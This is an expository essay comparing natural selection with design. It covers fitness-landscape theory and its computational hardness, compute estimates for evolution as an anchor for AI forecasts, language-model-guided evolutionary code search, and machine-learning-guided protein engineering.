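Biologists study this with a *fitness landscape*, which assigns a fitness to every possible genotype. Two genotypes are neighbours if they differ at one site, and a peak is a genotype with no fitter neighbours. If mutations are rare and selection is strong, each helpful mutation spreads through the whole population before the next one appears. The population then moves from one genotype to a fitter neighbour, and then to another, in an *adaptive walk*.

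*Epistasis* means that a mutation's effect depends on other genes. Suppose genotype ab has a fitness of 1.0, aB 1.1, Ab 0.9 and AB 1.3. Changing a to A is harmful alongside b but helpful alongside B, which is *sign epistasis*. If aB also had a fitness of 0.9, each mutation would be harmful without the other. This is *reciprocal sign epistasis*, and it leaves a population stuck at ab unless a change at a third site opens another route. Without sign epistasis, a helpful mutation stays helpful, so a walk over n sites with two variants each takes at most n steps.

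### Two models of a ten-letter genome

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, answer the objection that evolution would need an impossible number of trials. Someone who guesses a whole word of L letters at once, from an alphabet of K letters, needs K^L rounds on average. Selection keeps what works, so Wilf and Ewens keep each correct letter and redraw only the wrong ones, as Dembski and Marks did with the weasel phrase. The average number of rounds is then about

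(ln L + 0.577) / ln(K/(K − 1)) + 0.5.

For ten letters of DNA (L = 10, K = 4), this gives 10.5 rounds instead of 1,048,576. Doubling the length adds only 2.4 rounds.

Wilf and Ewens also apply the model to a genome of 20,000 genes, each with a 1 in 40 chance per year of producing a better version. The formula gives about 414 years, which is far too short, partly because it ignores that most helpful mutations die out by chance. If only 6% of them spread, as in Yudkowsky's example, the estimate rises to about 7,000 years, still without counting the time they take to spread.

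In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) ask how long evolution takes to discover a new function. In their basic model, all sequences without the function are equally fit, so selection doesn't favor any of them and mutations accumulate at random. If k of a sequence's L letters are wrong, a random mutation corrects one with probability k/(3L) and spoils a correct one with probability (L − k)/L. These probabilities are equal when three quarters of the letters are wrong, so a sequence that starts closer to the target tends to drift away. The average discovery time grows exponentially with L unless the target region is wide enough to reach that three-quarters point.

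With ten letters and a single target, a random starting sequence needs about 1.1 million mutations on average to reach the target. A sequence with only one wrong letter needs almost as many, 1,048,575. Its next mutation has a 1 in 30 chance of reaching the target, but if it misses, the sequence usually moves far from the target and takes a very long time to return.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that running many independent searches doesn't solve the problem if they start far from the target. They propose a *regeneration process* that keeps producing new starting sequences a few mutations away from the target. Gene duplication could do this, because one copy of a gene can mutate while the other keeps working. If each new copy has two wrong letters, the chance that its next two mutations correct both is 2/(3L)², where L is the length of the sequence. A ten-letter sequence therefore needs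 450 copies on average, and the number needed grows only with the square of the length.

| Letters | Mutations, if selection keeps each correct letter | Mutations, if selection gives no guidance | New copies, if each starts two mutations away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79 | 1.1 million | 450 |
| 20 | 199 | 1.1 trillion | 1,800 |
| 100 | 1,470 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 45,000 |

Wilke (2014), in *A critique of Chatterjee et al*, considers the argument convoluted and perhaps even tautological. The exponential time does follow fairly directly from the flat landscape, although Chatterjee and colleagues also analyse some landscapes with slopes. But the logarithm in Wilf and Ewens's result follows just as directly from assuming that selection can act on each letter separately. Neither model shows which assumption is closer to the truth for real genes. The regeneration process also needs an existing gene close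 to the target, and doesn't explain how that gene evolved.

### Single peaks that take exponentially long to climb

The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev studied landscapes between these extremes in papers from 2013 and 2019. He began with landscapes that have sign epistasis but no reciprocal sign epistasis. These have only one peak, and a short uphill path leads to it from every genotype, but a population may take a much longer path.

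A landscape with three sites shows how this can happen. In order of increasing fitness, its genotypes are

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

Each genotype differs from the next at one site, so 100 is the only peak. A walk from 000 can reach it in one step by changing the first site, or in seven steps by passing through all eight genotypes. If each step is a helpful mutation picked at random, the walk takes 3.1 steps on average. With 120 sites, the longest walk on a landscape of this kind takes about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps, although a one-step route still exists.

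Always choosing the fittest neighbour finds the short route here, but it fails on other landscapes. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a landscape with 120 sites and a single peak, taken from Kaznatcheev's 2019 paper. Even if a new mutation spread every second, reaching the peak would take longer than the time since the Big Bang.

Choosing helpful mutations at random can also fail to reach a peak in feasible time. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) adapts a theorem by Matoušek and Szabó, which shows that on some single-peaked landscapes this process almost always takes at least e^(c∛n) steps, where n is the number of sites in the genome and c is a constant. This eventually exceeds any power of n, but may not matter for small genomes. If c were 1, the bound would be about 140 steps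 for 120 sites and 10⁴³ for a million.

### Landscapes where every process is slow

Kaznatcheev's other result concerns the NK model, in which each of n sites contributes to fitness by an amount that depends on its own state and the states of K other sites. A computer can quickly find the best genotype if K is 1, but finding any peak is *PLS-complete* if K is 2.

PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly produce a first candidate, score any candidate, and either improve a candidate or confirm that it is a local optimum. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Each improvement is quick, but reaching a local optimum may take exponentially many improvements. A problem is PLS-complete if a quick way to solve it would provide a quick way to solve every problem in the class.

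The standard conjecture is that no such method exists. According to Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, most researchers believe this conjecture, and it resembles the better-known one that P ≠ NP.

The conjecture applies to evolution because a computer can simulate a population. If some combination of mutation, sex, recombination and drift could bring a population of manageable size to a peak on every NK landscape with K = 2, in a manageable number of generations, then simulating that population would solve every problem in PLS quickly. If the conjecture is true, no evolutionary process, including any that biologists have yet to discover, can reach a peak on all of these landscapes within those limits.

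Kaznatcheev proves, without relying on a conjecture, that on some of these landscapes every adaptive walk from certain genotypes to a peak takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some positive constant c.

Kaznatcheev and Volgering found landscapes where every uphill path from one particular genotype is exponentially long, even though sites interact very little. The sites form a chain of overlapping groups of at most four, and only sites in the same group interact. An algorithm given the interactions can work along the chain, recording the best result so far for each of the up to 16 possible settings of a group. It finds the best genotype in time roughly proportional to the chain's length, so the difficulty on these landscapes comes from restricting the search to uphill steps.

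### The same difficulty for gradient descent

Gradient descent also has hard cases. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) proved that finding a point where gradient descent stops within a bounded region is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, even with only two parameters. Such a point has a gradient of zero, or lies on the boundary with no way to improve without leaving the region. PPAD ∩ PLS is the class of problems that belong to both PLS and PPAD, and PPAD includes finding equilibria in games.

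A fast method for this problem would be surprising because, given any problem from PPAD and any problem from PLS, it could solve at least one of them, and researchers believe that the hardest problems in both classes are intractable. Guaranteeing a true local minimum is even harder, and no method can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

These hard cases depend on extreme precision. If the curvature is at most 1, a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the loss by at least half the square of the slope, as long as it stays inside the region. So while the slope is at least 0.001, each step lowers the loss by at least 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the loss can fall by at most 1 in total, the slope must drop below 0.001 within 2 million steps, regardless of the number of parameters. Each additional decimal place of precision multiplies this limit by 100, so reaching a slope of 10⁻⁵⁰ could take 2 ×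 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

A similar limit applies to selection. Suppose fitness can increase at most a hundredfold, and selection can't act on improvements smaller than 0.1%. An adaptive walk then has at most about 4,600 steps, because 1.001 multiplied by itself 4,600 times is about 100. A walk of 10³⁶ steps within that range would need average improvements of a few parts in 10³⁶, which are too small for selection to act on in any population. Selection can therefore quickly reach a genotype that no single mutation improves by as much as 0.1%. That genotype may still be far less fit than the peak, because many tiny improvements can add up.

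Selection and gradient descent can both take exponentially long to find an exact stopping point, and both can find an approximate one much sooner, so worst-case hardness gives no basis for ranking one above the other. The two theorems also cover different search spaces, strings for selection and continuous parameters for gradient descent.

### How common the hard landscapes are

The main objection to all these results is that the worst cases may be rare in nature. Srivastava and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether Kaznatcheev's landscapes exist in nature, and that his models greatly simplify evolution.

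Recent theory identifies large classes of landscapes on which adaptive walks reach a peak quickly. According to *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026), if n sites with two variants each interact only in pairs, and those pairs form a tree (a network without loops), no walk takes more than n(n + 1)/2 steps. For 120 sites, the limit is 7,260 steps. Slightly denser networks allow exponentially long walks, though such walks may be unlikely.

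Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, study *conditionally smooth* landscapes, where the sites can be ordered so that once the earlier sites are right, one state of the next site is always better. Choosing helpful mutations at random reaches the peak quickly on all such landscapes. For 120 sites in a single chain, it takes at most 7,141 steps on average. Always choosing the fittest neighbour can take exponentially long, but if one step in ten is a random helpful mutation instead, the average is at most ten times the bound for random choice. Real populations don't reliably pick the fittest available mutation, so landscapes that are hard only for that rule are probably not much of an obstacle to them.

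Measured landscapes also look more favourable than their many peaks suggest. In an early study of five mutations that together make bacteria highly resistant to an antibiotic, resistance increased at every step in only 18 of the 120 possible orders. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou and colleagues (2023) measured more than 260,000 versions of a bacterial enzyme gene and found 514 peaks, but many uphill paths led to the highest ones. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape* reports 2,092 peaks among 17,765 versions of a DNA site where a regulatory protein binds, only 58 of which gave stronger repression than the natural sequence.

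A population may not take an uphill path to a high peak even when one exists. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* tested this by simulating 1,000 adaptive walks on each of 200 random fitness landscapes for RNA molecules. Under the natural pairing rules, more than 80% of the walks reached the highest fitness on average.

These results are good evidence that rugged landscapes need not trap populations on low peaks, but weak evidence about very long walks. Papkou's landscape covers only nine letters of DNA, so even its longest possible walk would be short compared with those in the theorems. Researchers looking for exponential growth would have to measure how the length of a typical walk increases as they include more sites.

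Kaznatcheev finds some support for long walks in an experiment where *E. coli* was still gaining fitness after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. This suggests the bacteria had not reached a peak. But a smooth landscape with many small improvements could produce the same result, and Kaznatcheev notes that the population might also have crossed small valleys between peaks.

### Confusing time to a peak with time to adapt

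A population can become much fitter without ever reaching a peak, so the time needed to reach a peak is not a measure of the time needed to adapt. Even in the easy model with 100 letters, getting from 75 wrong letters to 10 takes about 590 mutations, while correcting the last 10 takes about 880. On a hard landscape the difference can be far larger.

A time estimate that specifies neither a landscape nor a level of fitness is a sign of this mistake. For example, K^L is the time to find one exact sequence by blind guessing.

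## Judging claims that design outpaces natural selection

Arguments that design is far faster than natural selection often start with how long one improvement takes to spread through a population. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives formulas for a mutation whose carriers have 1 + s times as many children as everyone else. The mutation has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. If s = 0.03 and N = 100,000, the chance is about 6% and the spread takes about 768 generations.

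The time follows from compound growth, because each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1 + s. That ratio starts near 1/N, with a single carrier, and ends near N, with a single non-carrier, so it has to grow by a factor of about N². Making the population five times as large therefore raises the time only to 875 generations. A weaker mutation, with an advantage of 1%, needs 2,763 generations to spread through a million individuals.

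Mutations that depend on each other have to spread one after another, which takes even longer. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to individuals who also have mutation A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, so its chance of spreading is 0.1% instead of 10%. The essay points out that a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in one afternoon.

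Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this limit on evolution "serial depth" and illustrates it with the human brain. Selection on intelligence was probably intense among our ancestors, yet the human brain still looks much like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, because a few hundred thousand generations were too few to build deep new machinery. This is weak evidence for the theory, since enlarging an existing brain may simply have worked well.

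Yudkowsky concludes that any given advance should be easier for engineers than for natural selection, although selection has a head start of hundreds of millions of years. For example, evolution has produced the freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because half a wheel is rarely useful. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and work toward it.

### Waiting times, parallel trials and real-world tests

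The figure of 768 generations leaves out the wait for the mutation to appear. Suppose one particular DNA letter has to change, and a copying error changes it once in 100 million births. In a population of a million, the mutation appears about once every 100 generations. Only 6% of these mutations survive and spread, so the average wait for one that does is about 1,700 generations, and the spread takes another 921. In a population of 100 million, the wait falls to about 17 generations, while the spread takes 1,228. A large population therefore tests many mutations in parallel, but its size doesn't make a good one spread faster.

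Several mutations can spread at once. If 100 independent mutations, each with a 3% advantage, are always spreading through a population of 100,000, one reaches the whole population about every eight generations. Even dependent mutations can overlap, as Yudkowsky agreed in a reply to a comment on *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. A mutation reaches half the population after 384 generations, half the time it needs to reach everyone, and a second mutation that depends on it then has half its full advantage. Ten such mutations in a chain would take 7,680 generations if each waited for the previous one to reach everyone, but only about 4,200 if each started when the previous one had reached half the population.

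How long 4,200 generations take depends on the organism. At 20 years per generation, they take 84,000 years. For a microbe that divides every half hour, they take about three months, no longer than many engineering projects.

Theory gives only upper limits on how many bits selection can gain per generation. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites limits that David MacKay calculated for sexual and asexual populations, using a simple model in which each gene adds separately to fitness.

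The quality of the tests differs too. An organism's life tests its whole design under real conditions, including dangers that no designer would have thought of. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution got this environment "for free", whereas anyone simulating evolution has to provide it. A designer can reject a bad idea in seconds by imagining how it would fail, but only if the designer's model includes that failure. Life is a noisy test, though, and a mutation with a 3% advantage disappears by chance 94% of the time.

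Designers also fail at things that evolution has done. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* concedes that engineers can't build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. Yudkowsky believes evolution's head start explains this, but the problem may instead be unusually hard to solve by reasoning. Nobody has run both processes from the same starting point, so the example can't show which explanation is right. Commenters on the essay argued that reasoning needs a base of knowledge, and that trial and error may do better when engineers don't understand a system well enough to find even a 1% improvement. Another commenter described a case that favors design, in which a fellow student spent half a semester evolving a circuit that passed seven bits from its inputs to its outputs in order. A designer could do the same with seven wires.

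### The price of evolution in computer operations

Comparing years with hours doesn't account for how much work is done in each. Several people have tried to measure evolution's work in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's insects, about 10¹⁹ of them with 10⁵ neurons each, have 10²⁴ neurons in total, and that other animals might raise this to 10²⁵. Simulating one neuron takes from a few operations per second to about 10¹⁰, depending on the level of detail. They calculated that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take a computer running at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, although the inputs they list give about 10³⁴ for the low end. The total number of operations over the year is about 30 million times the number per second, or roughly 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹.

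Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a brain like a nematode worm's, performing about 10⁴ operations per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

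This counts only what happens inside brains. In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022), Nuño Sempere objected that neurons respond to their surroundings, so a computer would have to simulate those surroundings too. A world as simple as a video game would add almost nothing to the total, but a detailed copy of the Earth could multiply it enormously. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward intelligence would probably work better than a copy of nature. They also expect that skipping evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, would reduce the computation needed, but they can't say whether by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

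Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimated the total differently, by asking how many operations the solar energy reaching Earth could power if all of it were used as efficiently as a human body or brain uses energy. Their upper limits, from a draft, are 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Both are slightly below Cotra's figure, but the inputs are so rough that a factor of two to five hardly counts as a disagreement.

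Even with better inputs, the estimate would only measure the computation needed for one success, and every civilization will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would be true even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A second run of 10⁴¹ operations might therefore produce nothing intelligent.

By 2026, developments in AI had made the estimate less important but had not tested it. Cotra had given it a weight of only 10%, and the full forecast pointed to the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander concludes that this date now looks too late, mainly because Cotra underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Computation adjusted for better algorithms had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. The retrospective also gives the evolution estimate as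 10⁴⁵, 10,000 times Cotra's figure. A more critical reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that Cotra got the computation needed for human-level AI seriously wrong.

The largest training run that Epoch AI, a research group, listed in mid-2026 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or one 200-trillionth of 10⁴¹. AI systems can already complete some software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so reaching this level took far less computation than evolution did. This is consistent with 10⁴¹ FLOP as an upper limit on what human-level AI would need, but it doesn't show that the figure is right or that engineers search 200 trillion times as efficiently as evolution. The efficiency comparison fails because the models learned from text written by people whose brains had already evolved.

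### What the designer's brain cost

The same problem affects Cynthia Kenyon's comparison of one hour of a graduate student's work with a billion years of evolution. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a person takes about a billion seconds to reach peak productivity. The amount of computation attributed to the student therefore depends on whether we count only that hour or also the years of learning before it.

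| Included in the student's cost | Operations | Evolution's 10⁴¹ divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of thought | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10²² |
| Growing up and education | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁷ |
| 400 years of thought by 7 billion people | 9 × 10³⁴ | 10⁶ |
| The evolution of the brain | 10⁴¹ | 1 |

Each row includes the rows above it. The third row is far too high as an estimate of what went into science, since the population used to be much smaller and most people are not scientists. Yudkowsky estimates that all living human brains together perform roughly 10²⁶ operations per second, and similarly argues that only a small part of this ever goes into solving scientific problems.

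Which row to use depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to hire an engineer or run a genetic algorithm should use the first, because the engineer's brain and education already exist. Someone asking which process can produce complex designs from nothing has to include the last. It is a mistake to start the two counts at different points, for example by counting evolution's whole history but only one hour of the designer's work. A population evolving a new trait also starts with working genomes, so if the designer's count covers only that hour, evolution's should cover only the generations since the new problem arose.

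### Learning that outlives the learner

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, AI researcher Quintin Pope attributes much of human progress to culture. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only the genome, which has limited space, carries information to the next generation. Humans also pass on some of what they learn.

Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while the genome gets one. If one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genome.

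This plausibly explains why human abilities grew so quickly while the brain changed little. It also means that Kenyon's student owes much of the hour's work to earlier generations. But the number is little more than a guess, because it counts updates without measuring how useful each one is, and the fraction that survives is an assumption. If that fraction were one in a billion, culture and genome would advance at about the same rate. The argument also doesn't show that foresight beats trial and error, because people also learn by trying things, and cultures can keep a technique without knowing why it works.

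Pope's main conclusion is that human evolution does not support some researchers' expectation that an AI's abilities will leap ahead suddenly during training. Human abilities did leap ahead after a long period of slow evolution, but Pope argues that this happened because evolution had been discarding almost everything that brains learned. AI developers already spend most of their computation on the learning itself, so they have no comparable waste to eliminate. Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up sharply for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

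### Language models that propose the mutations

Natural selection and human engineering differ in so many ways that no single ratio can isolate the value of informed proposals. Researchers can test this more cleanly with language models by keeping an evolutionary algorithm's scoring and selection and changing only the source of the mutations.

FunSearch was an early system of this kind. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), it used a language model to rewrite short pieces of code, guided by a score. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on whole programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. A language model then proposes changes to stored programs, the evaluator scores the results, and the best correct ones go back into the store. The model's weights don't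 change. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies a similar loop to finding grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without certain patterns.

These systems can succeed with few trials. A later one, ShinkaEvolve, matched or beat the best known solutions to several problems with as few as 150 samples. But such results don't show how well random mutation would have done on the same problems.

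Siper, Khalifa and Togelius made that comparison in *ELMER* (2026) for programs that trade in financial markets. They ran 36 searches for each way of making changes, with 1,000 evaluations per search. The score was the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. The table shows the best score found so far, averaged over the whole search, so finding good programs early raises the average.

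| Source of the changes | Average best score so far |
|---|---|
| Language model with no special training | −0.11 |
| Model trained on examples of useful changes | 0.49 |
| Same, also trained on how much each change alters behaviour | 0.53 |
| Same, with further training to control the size of changes | 0.75 |
| Fully trained model that edits code instead of English descriptions | 0.69 |
| Random edits from a hand-designed set | 0.57 |

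The fully trained model beat random edits by about a third on this measure. By the end of the search its lead was smaller, at 1.44 to 1.19. On later market data that played no part in the search, the model scored 0.45 and random edits scored 0.35. Siper and colleagues did not test whether the difference on the later data could be due to chance.

The untrained model did much worse than random edits, despite its broad knowledge of language and code. The knowledge that helped came from training on this task. To produce the training examples, Siper and colleagues took programs that already scored well, used the hand-designed edits to make them worse step by step, and reversed the steps. This required running the programs behind about 45,000 changes. Counting each change as one evaluation and dividing the total among the model's 36 searches adds about 1,250 evaluations to each search's 1,000.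 The added evaluations per search would decrease if people used the model for more searches.

Informed search can also learn more from each test. *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes Feedback Descent, a method that gives a language model written comments as well as scores. In drug design, for example, a comment might explain that a molecule binds weakly because it lacks a certain chemical group. Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer docking simulations, which estimate how well a molecule binds to its target, than the reinforcement learning method REINVENT.

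For several targets, Feedback Descent found molecules that scored better than 99.9% of a database of 260,000 compounds. Relative to that database, this amounts to about 10 bits, and random draws would take about 1,000 simulations to do as well. In several cases it matched or beat the best compound in the database, or about 18 bits. It also improved prompts for language models. Across four tasks it was competitive with GEPA, an evolutionary method built for that purpose, and beat the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

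The factor of 3.8 combines two advantages, since the language model had already been trained on some chemistry and the evaluator returned more than a score. Running the same model with scores alone would separate their effects.

### How much of the gain was there beforehand

If a language model's proposals are already good, selection may add little. Gideoni, Risi and Gal tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), using nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Their simplest method asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best. A slightly more complex method showed the model a random sample of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring the better ones. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, which uses more elaborate selection. With a budget of $20 per problem, the simplest method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve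 on four of the nine problems, and the second did so on six. These counts are rough because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, but they give little sign that its selection helped much.

ShinkaEvolve did better when its prompt contained more expert advice. One problem is to fit 26 circles in a square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The standard prompt includes the best known result, advice on where to put large and small circles, and a recommended software package. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three runs with a prompt that left out most of the expert advice.

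The way people set up a problem can matter even more. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and be easier to optimize, and all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same budget. About 95% of the total improvement therefore came after people changed the search space.

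In these experiments, most of the measurable gain depended on knowledge in the model, the prompt or the problem's setup, though the share varies by problem. Active information is meant to measure this contribution. The discoveries are still real, and using what is already known is much of what people mean by design. But a system's success over random mutation is evidence of a better search procedure only if both start with the same knowledge.

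Search may matter more on some problems. In one of the nine, the goal is to arrange as many equal spheres as possible so that they all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while none of the three methods in the study got past 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so we can't tell from the published results how much of its lead came from its search.

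## Comparing directed evolution with model-guided protein design

Protein engineering allows a fairer test of informed search than most fields do, because two methods can start from the same protein and use the same laboratory test, or *assay*, and researchers can count the altered versions, or *variants*, measured with each method. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and a gene specifies their order. Fitness here means how well the protein does the job engineers chose for it, such as binding to an antibody or speeding up a reaction.

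### One round of each method

*Directed evolution* begins with a protein that already does the desired job to some extent. Engineers make many mutated copies of its gene, either by copying the whole gene with random errors or by trying every amino acid at one chosen position. They put the copies into bacteria, so that each colony makes a single variant, and grow the colonies in separate wells, usually 96 to a plate. Then they measure the protein's fitness in each well. They use the best variant as the parent for the next round and discard the others, usually without sequencing their genes. This search is greedy, so it can get stuck when mutations help only in combination.

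In a model-guided round, engineers also sequence the genes of the variants they measure, including the failures. They train a model to predict fitness from sequence, then use it to score every combination of mutations under consideration. The next batch usually mixes variants with high predicted fitness and variants whose predictions are uncertain. The engineers order DNA for that batch, measure the variants' fitness, and retrain the model on all the data.

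A model can also learn from natural proteins. A *protein language model* learns to fill in missing amino acids in natural sequences, so it can rank mutations before anyone has measured them. Mutations that fit the general patterns of natural proteins are less likely to make a protein unstable or misfolded. *Efficient evolution of human antibodies from general protein language models* calls this fit "evolutionary plausibility" and uses it to choose mutations. Engineers can use natural sequences to choose the first batch of variants and measurements to choose later ones.

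### Finding the best of 160,000 variants

In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016) studied GB1, a small protein that binds to antibodies. They varied four of its 56 positions, which gives 20⁴ = 160,000 possible variants, and measured 149,361 of them. Finding the best of 160,000 variants takes log₂ 160,000 = 17.3 bits of information. Only 2.4% of the measured variants beat the natural protein, so starting from it already supplies about 5.4 bits.

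With these measurements, researchers can simulate a search by looking up each variant's fitness. In *Machine Learning-Assisted Directed Protein Evolution with Combinatorial Libraries*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2019) compared three methods, using about 570 measurements for each. The greedy walk tried every amino acid at each of the four positions, fixed the best change, and repeated this for the remaining positions. Recombination measured random variants and combined the amino acids found in the top three. The model-guided method trained small neural networks on 470 random variants, then measured the 100 variants the networks ranked highest.

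In the table, the natural protein has a fitness of 1 and the best variant has 8.76. The figure for random sampling is 570 divided by 149,361. The values in bits are each method's active information relative to random sampling.

| Method | Chance of finding the best variant | Bits gained over random sampling | Average fitness reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.4% | 0 | not given |
| Recombination | 4.0% | 3.4 | 5.93 |
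| Greedy walk | 4.9% | 3.7 | 5.41 |
| Model-guided | 8.2% | 4.4 | 6.42 |

The model therefore added 0.7 bits to what the greedy walk achieved, although the correlation between its predictions and the measured values was only 0.41.

Even the model's small lead over the greedy walk depends on how the measurements are counted. The walk needs only 190 different variants, because it tries 19 changes at each of four positions, then at each of the remaining three, two and one. Wu, Kan and colleagues counted three measurements per variant, since a random library contains duplicates and engineers have to sample about three times as many to catch nearly every variant. If engineers ordered the exact variants instead, 570 measurements would be enough for three walks from different random starting points. Each walk has a 4.9% chance of finding the best variant, so at least one of the three would find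 it 14% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the model. However, the walks would take four rounds, while the model takes two.

GB1 is also a favourable test for models. Wu, Dai and colleagues chose the four positions because mutations there interact strongly. Those positions account for 12 of the 20 strongest positive pairwise interactions in the whole protein.

### Tests on more landscapes

*Evaluation of the Generalizability of Machine Learning-Assisted Protein Engineering Methods* (Li, 2025) repeated such simulations on 16 landscapes, each with three or four variable positions, from six protein systems. The main averages cover the 12 landscapes where at least 1% of variants work.

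A model trained on random variants needed 192 measurements to beat a greedy walk, which used only 58 or 77, depending on the number of positions. The strongest kind of directed evolution in the study measures each mutation on its own, adds up the effects and tests the 96 most promising combinations. It used at most 173 measurements, while the model needed 480 to find the best variant as often. Both kinds of directed evolution therefore got more from each measurement, up to the point where they stopped.

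The model has the advantage of improving with more data. But a team with 480 measurements could also run six greedy walks on four positions, and the best of six would usually beat the average walk. Li acknowledges that a fair comparison is difficult, partly because real libraries contain duplicates. Allowing for duplicates would raise the number of measurements needed for a four-position walk from 77 to about 230.

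Models helped most where directed evolution did worst, on landscapes with few working variants, many local peaks and strong interactions between mutations. On one landscape for an enzyme that makes tryptophan, only 2% of variants worked, and model guidance reached 3.5 times the fitness of the greedy walk.

Li also used prior knowledge to choose the training examples. Six predictors that use no measurements each ranked the variants, and the examples came from the top eighth of each ranking. This raised the chance of finding the best variant by 9% to 77%, depending on the number of measurements. Sampling only variants within two mutations of the starting protein also beat random sampling in most cases. But for one enzyme, two predictors based on protein structure were worse than chance at telling working variants from nonworking ones, and using them made the search worse.

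### Results in the laboratory

In *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025) repeatedly used a model to guide changes to an enzyme that makes two forms of a ring-shaped molecule, only one of which they wanted. They varied five positions in the enzyme, which gives 3.2 million possible variants. No single mutation helped much, and combining the most promising ones also failed.

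They then measured 216 random variants, trained a model, and measured two batches of 90 variants that the model proposed. The yield of the desired form rose from 12% to 93% after measuring 396 variants, or about 0.01% of the possibilities. This total excludes the earlier tests of single mutations.

In the first batch, nearly a third of the model's 90 proposals beat the best of the 216 earlier random variants. One more random variant would have had a 1 in 217 chance of beating that best variant, so 90 more would have produced 0.4 such variants on average. The model's success rate was about 70 times the random rate, or 6 bits per proposal.

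This is strong evidence that the model beat random sampling, but weaker evidence that it beat directed evolution. Yang and colleagues estimated that a greedy walk would have taken about five rounds and more screening, but they didn't run one. They note that proving their method's advantage would require testing every such walk.

Other projects report large improvements that are harder to compare. EVOLVEpro, described in *Rapid in silico directed evolution by a protein language model with EVOLVEpro* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2024), combines a protein language model with a predictor trained on measurements. *Foundation models in bioinformatics* reports that it achieved improvements of up to 100-fold across six proteins. Valence Labs' summary of the work, *Rapid protein evolution by few-shot learning with a protein language model*, gives a range of 2-fold to 500-fold, sometimes after only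 four rounds. These ratios depend heavily on how poor the starting protein was. Judging efficiency also requires knowing how many variants were measured and what directed evolution achieved from the same starting protein.

Arc Institute's *MULTI-evolve* uses a single round of machine learning to find variants with up to seven mutations. Its models train on about 200 variants, mostly with one or two mutations each. Pairs are useful because they show how mutations interact and are few enough to measure. Fifteen helpful mutations form 105 pairs but 32,768 combinations of all sizes. In tests on 12 existing datasets, the models identified top performers more than half the time, and the laboratory work produced highly active variants of three proteins.

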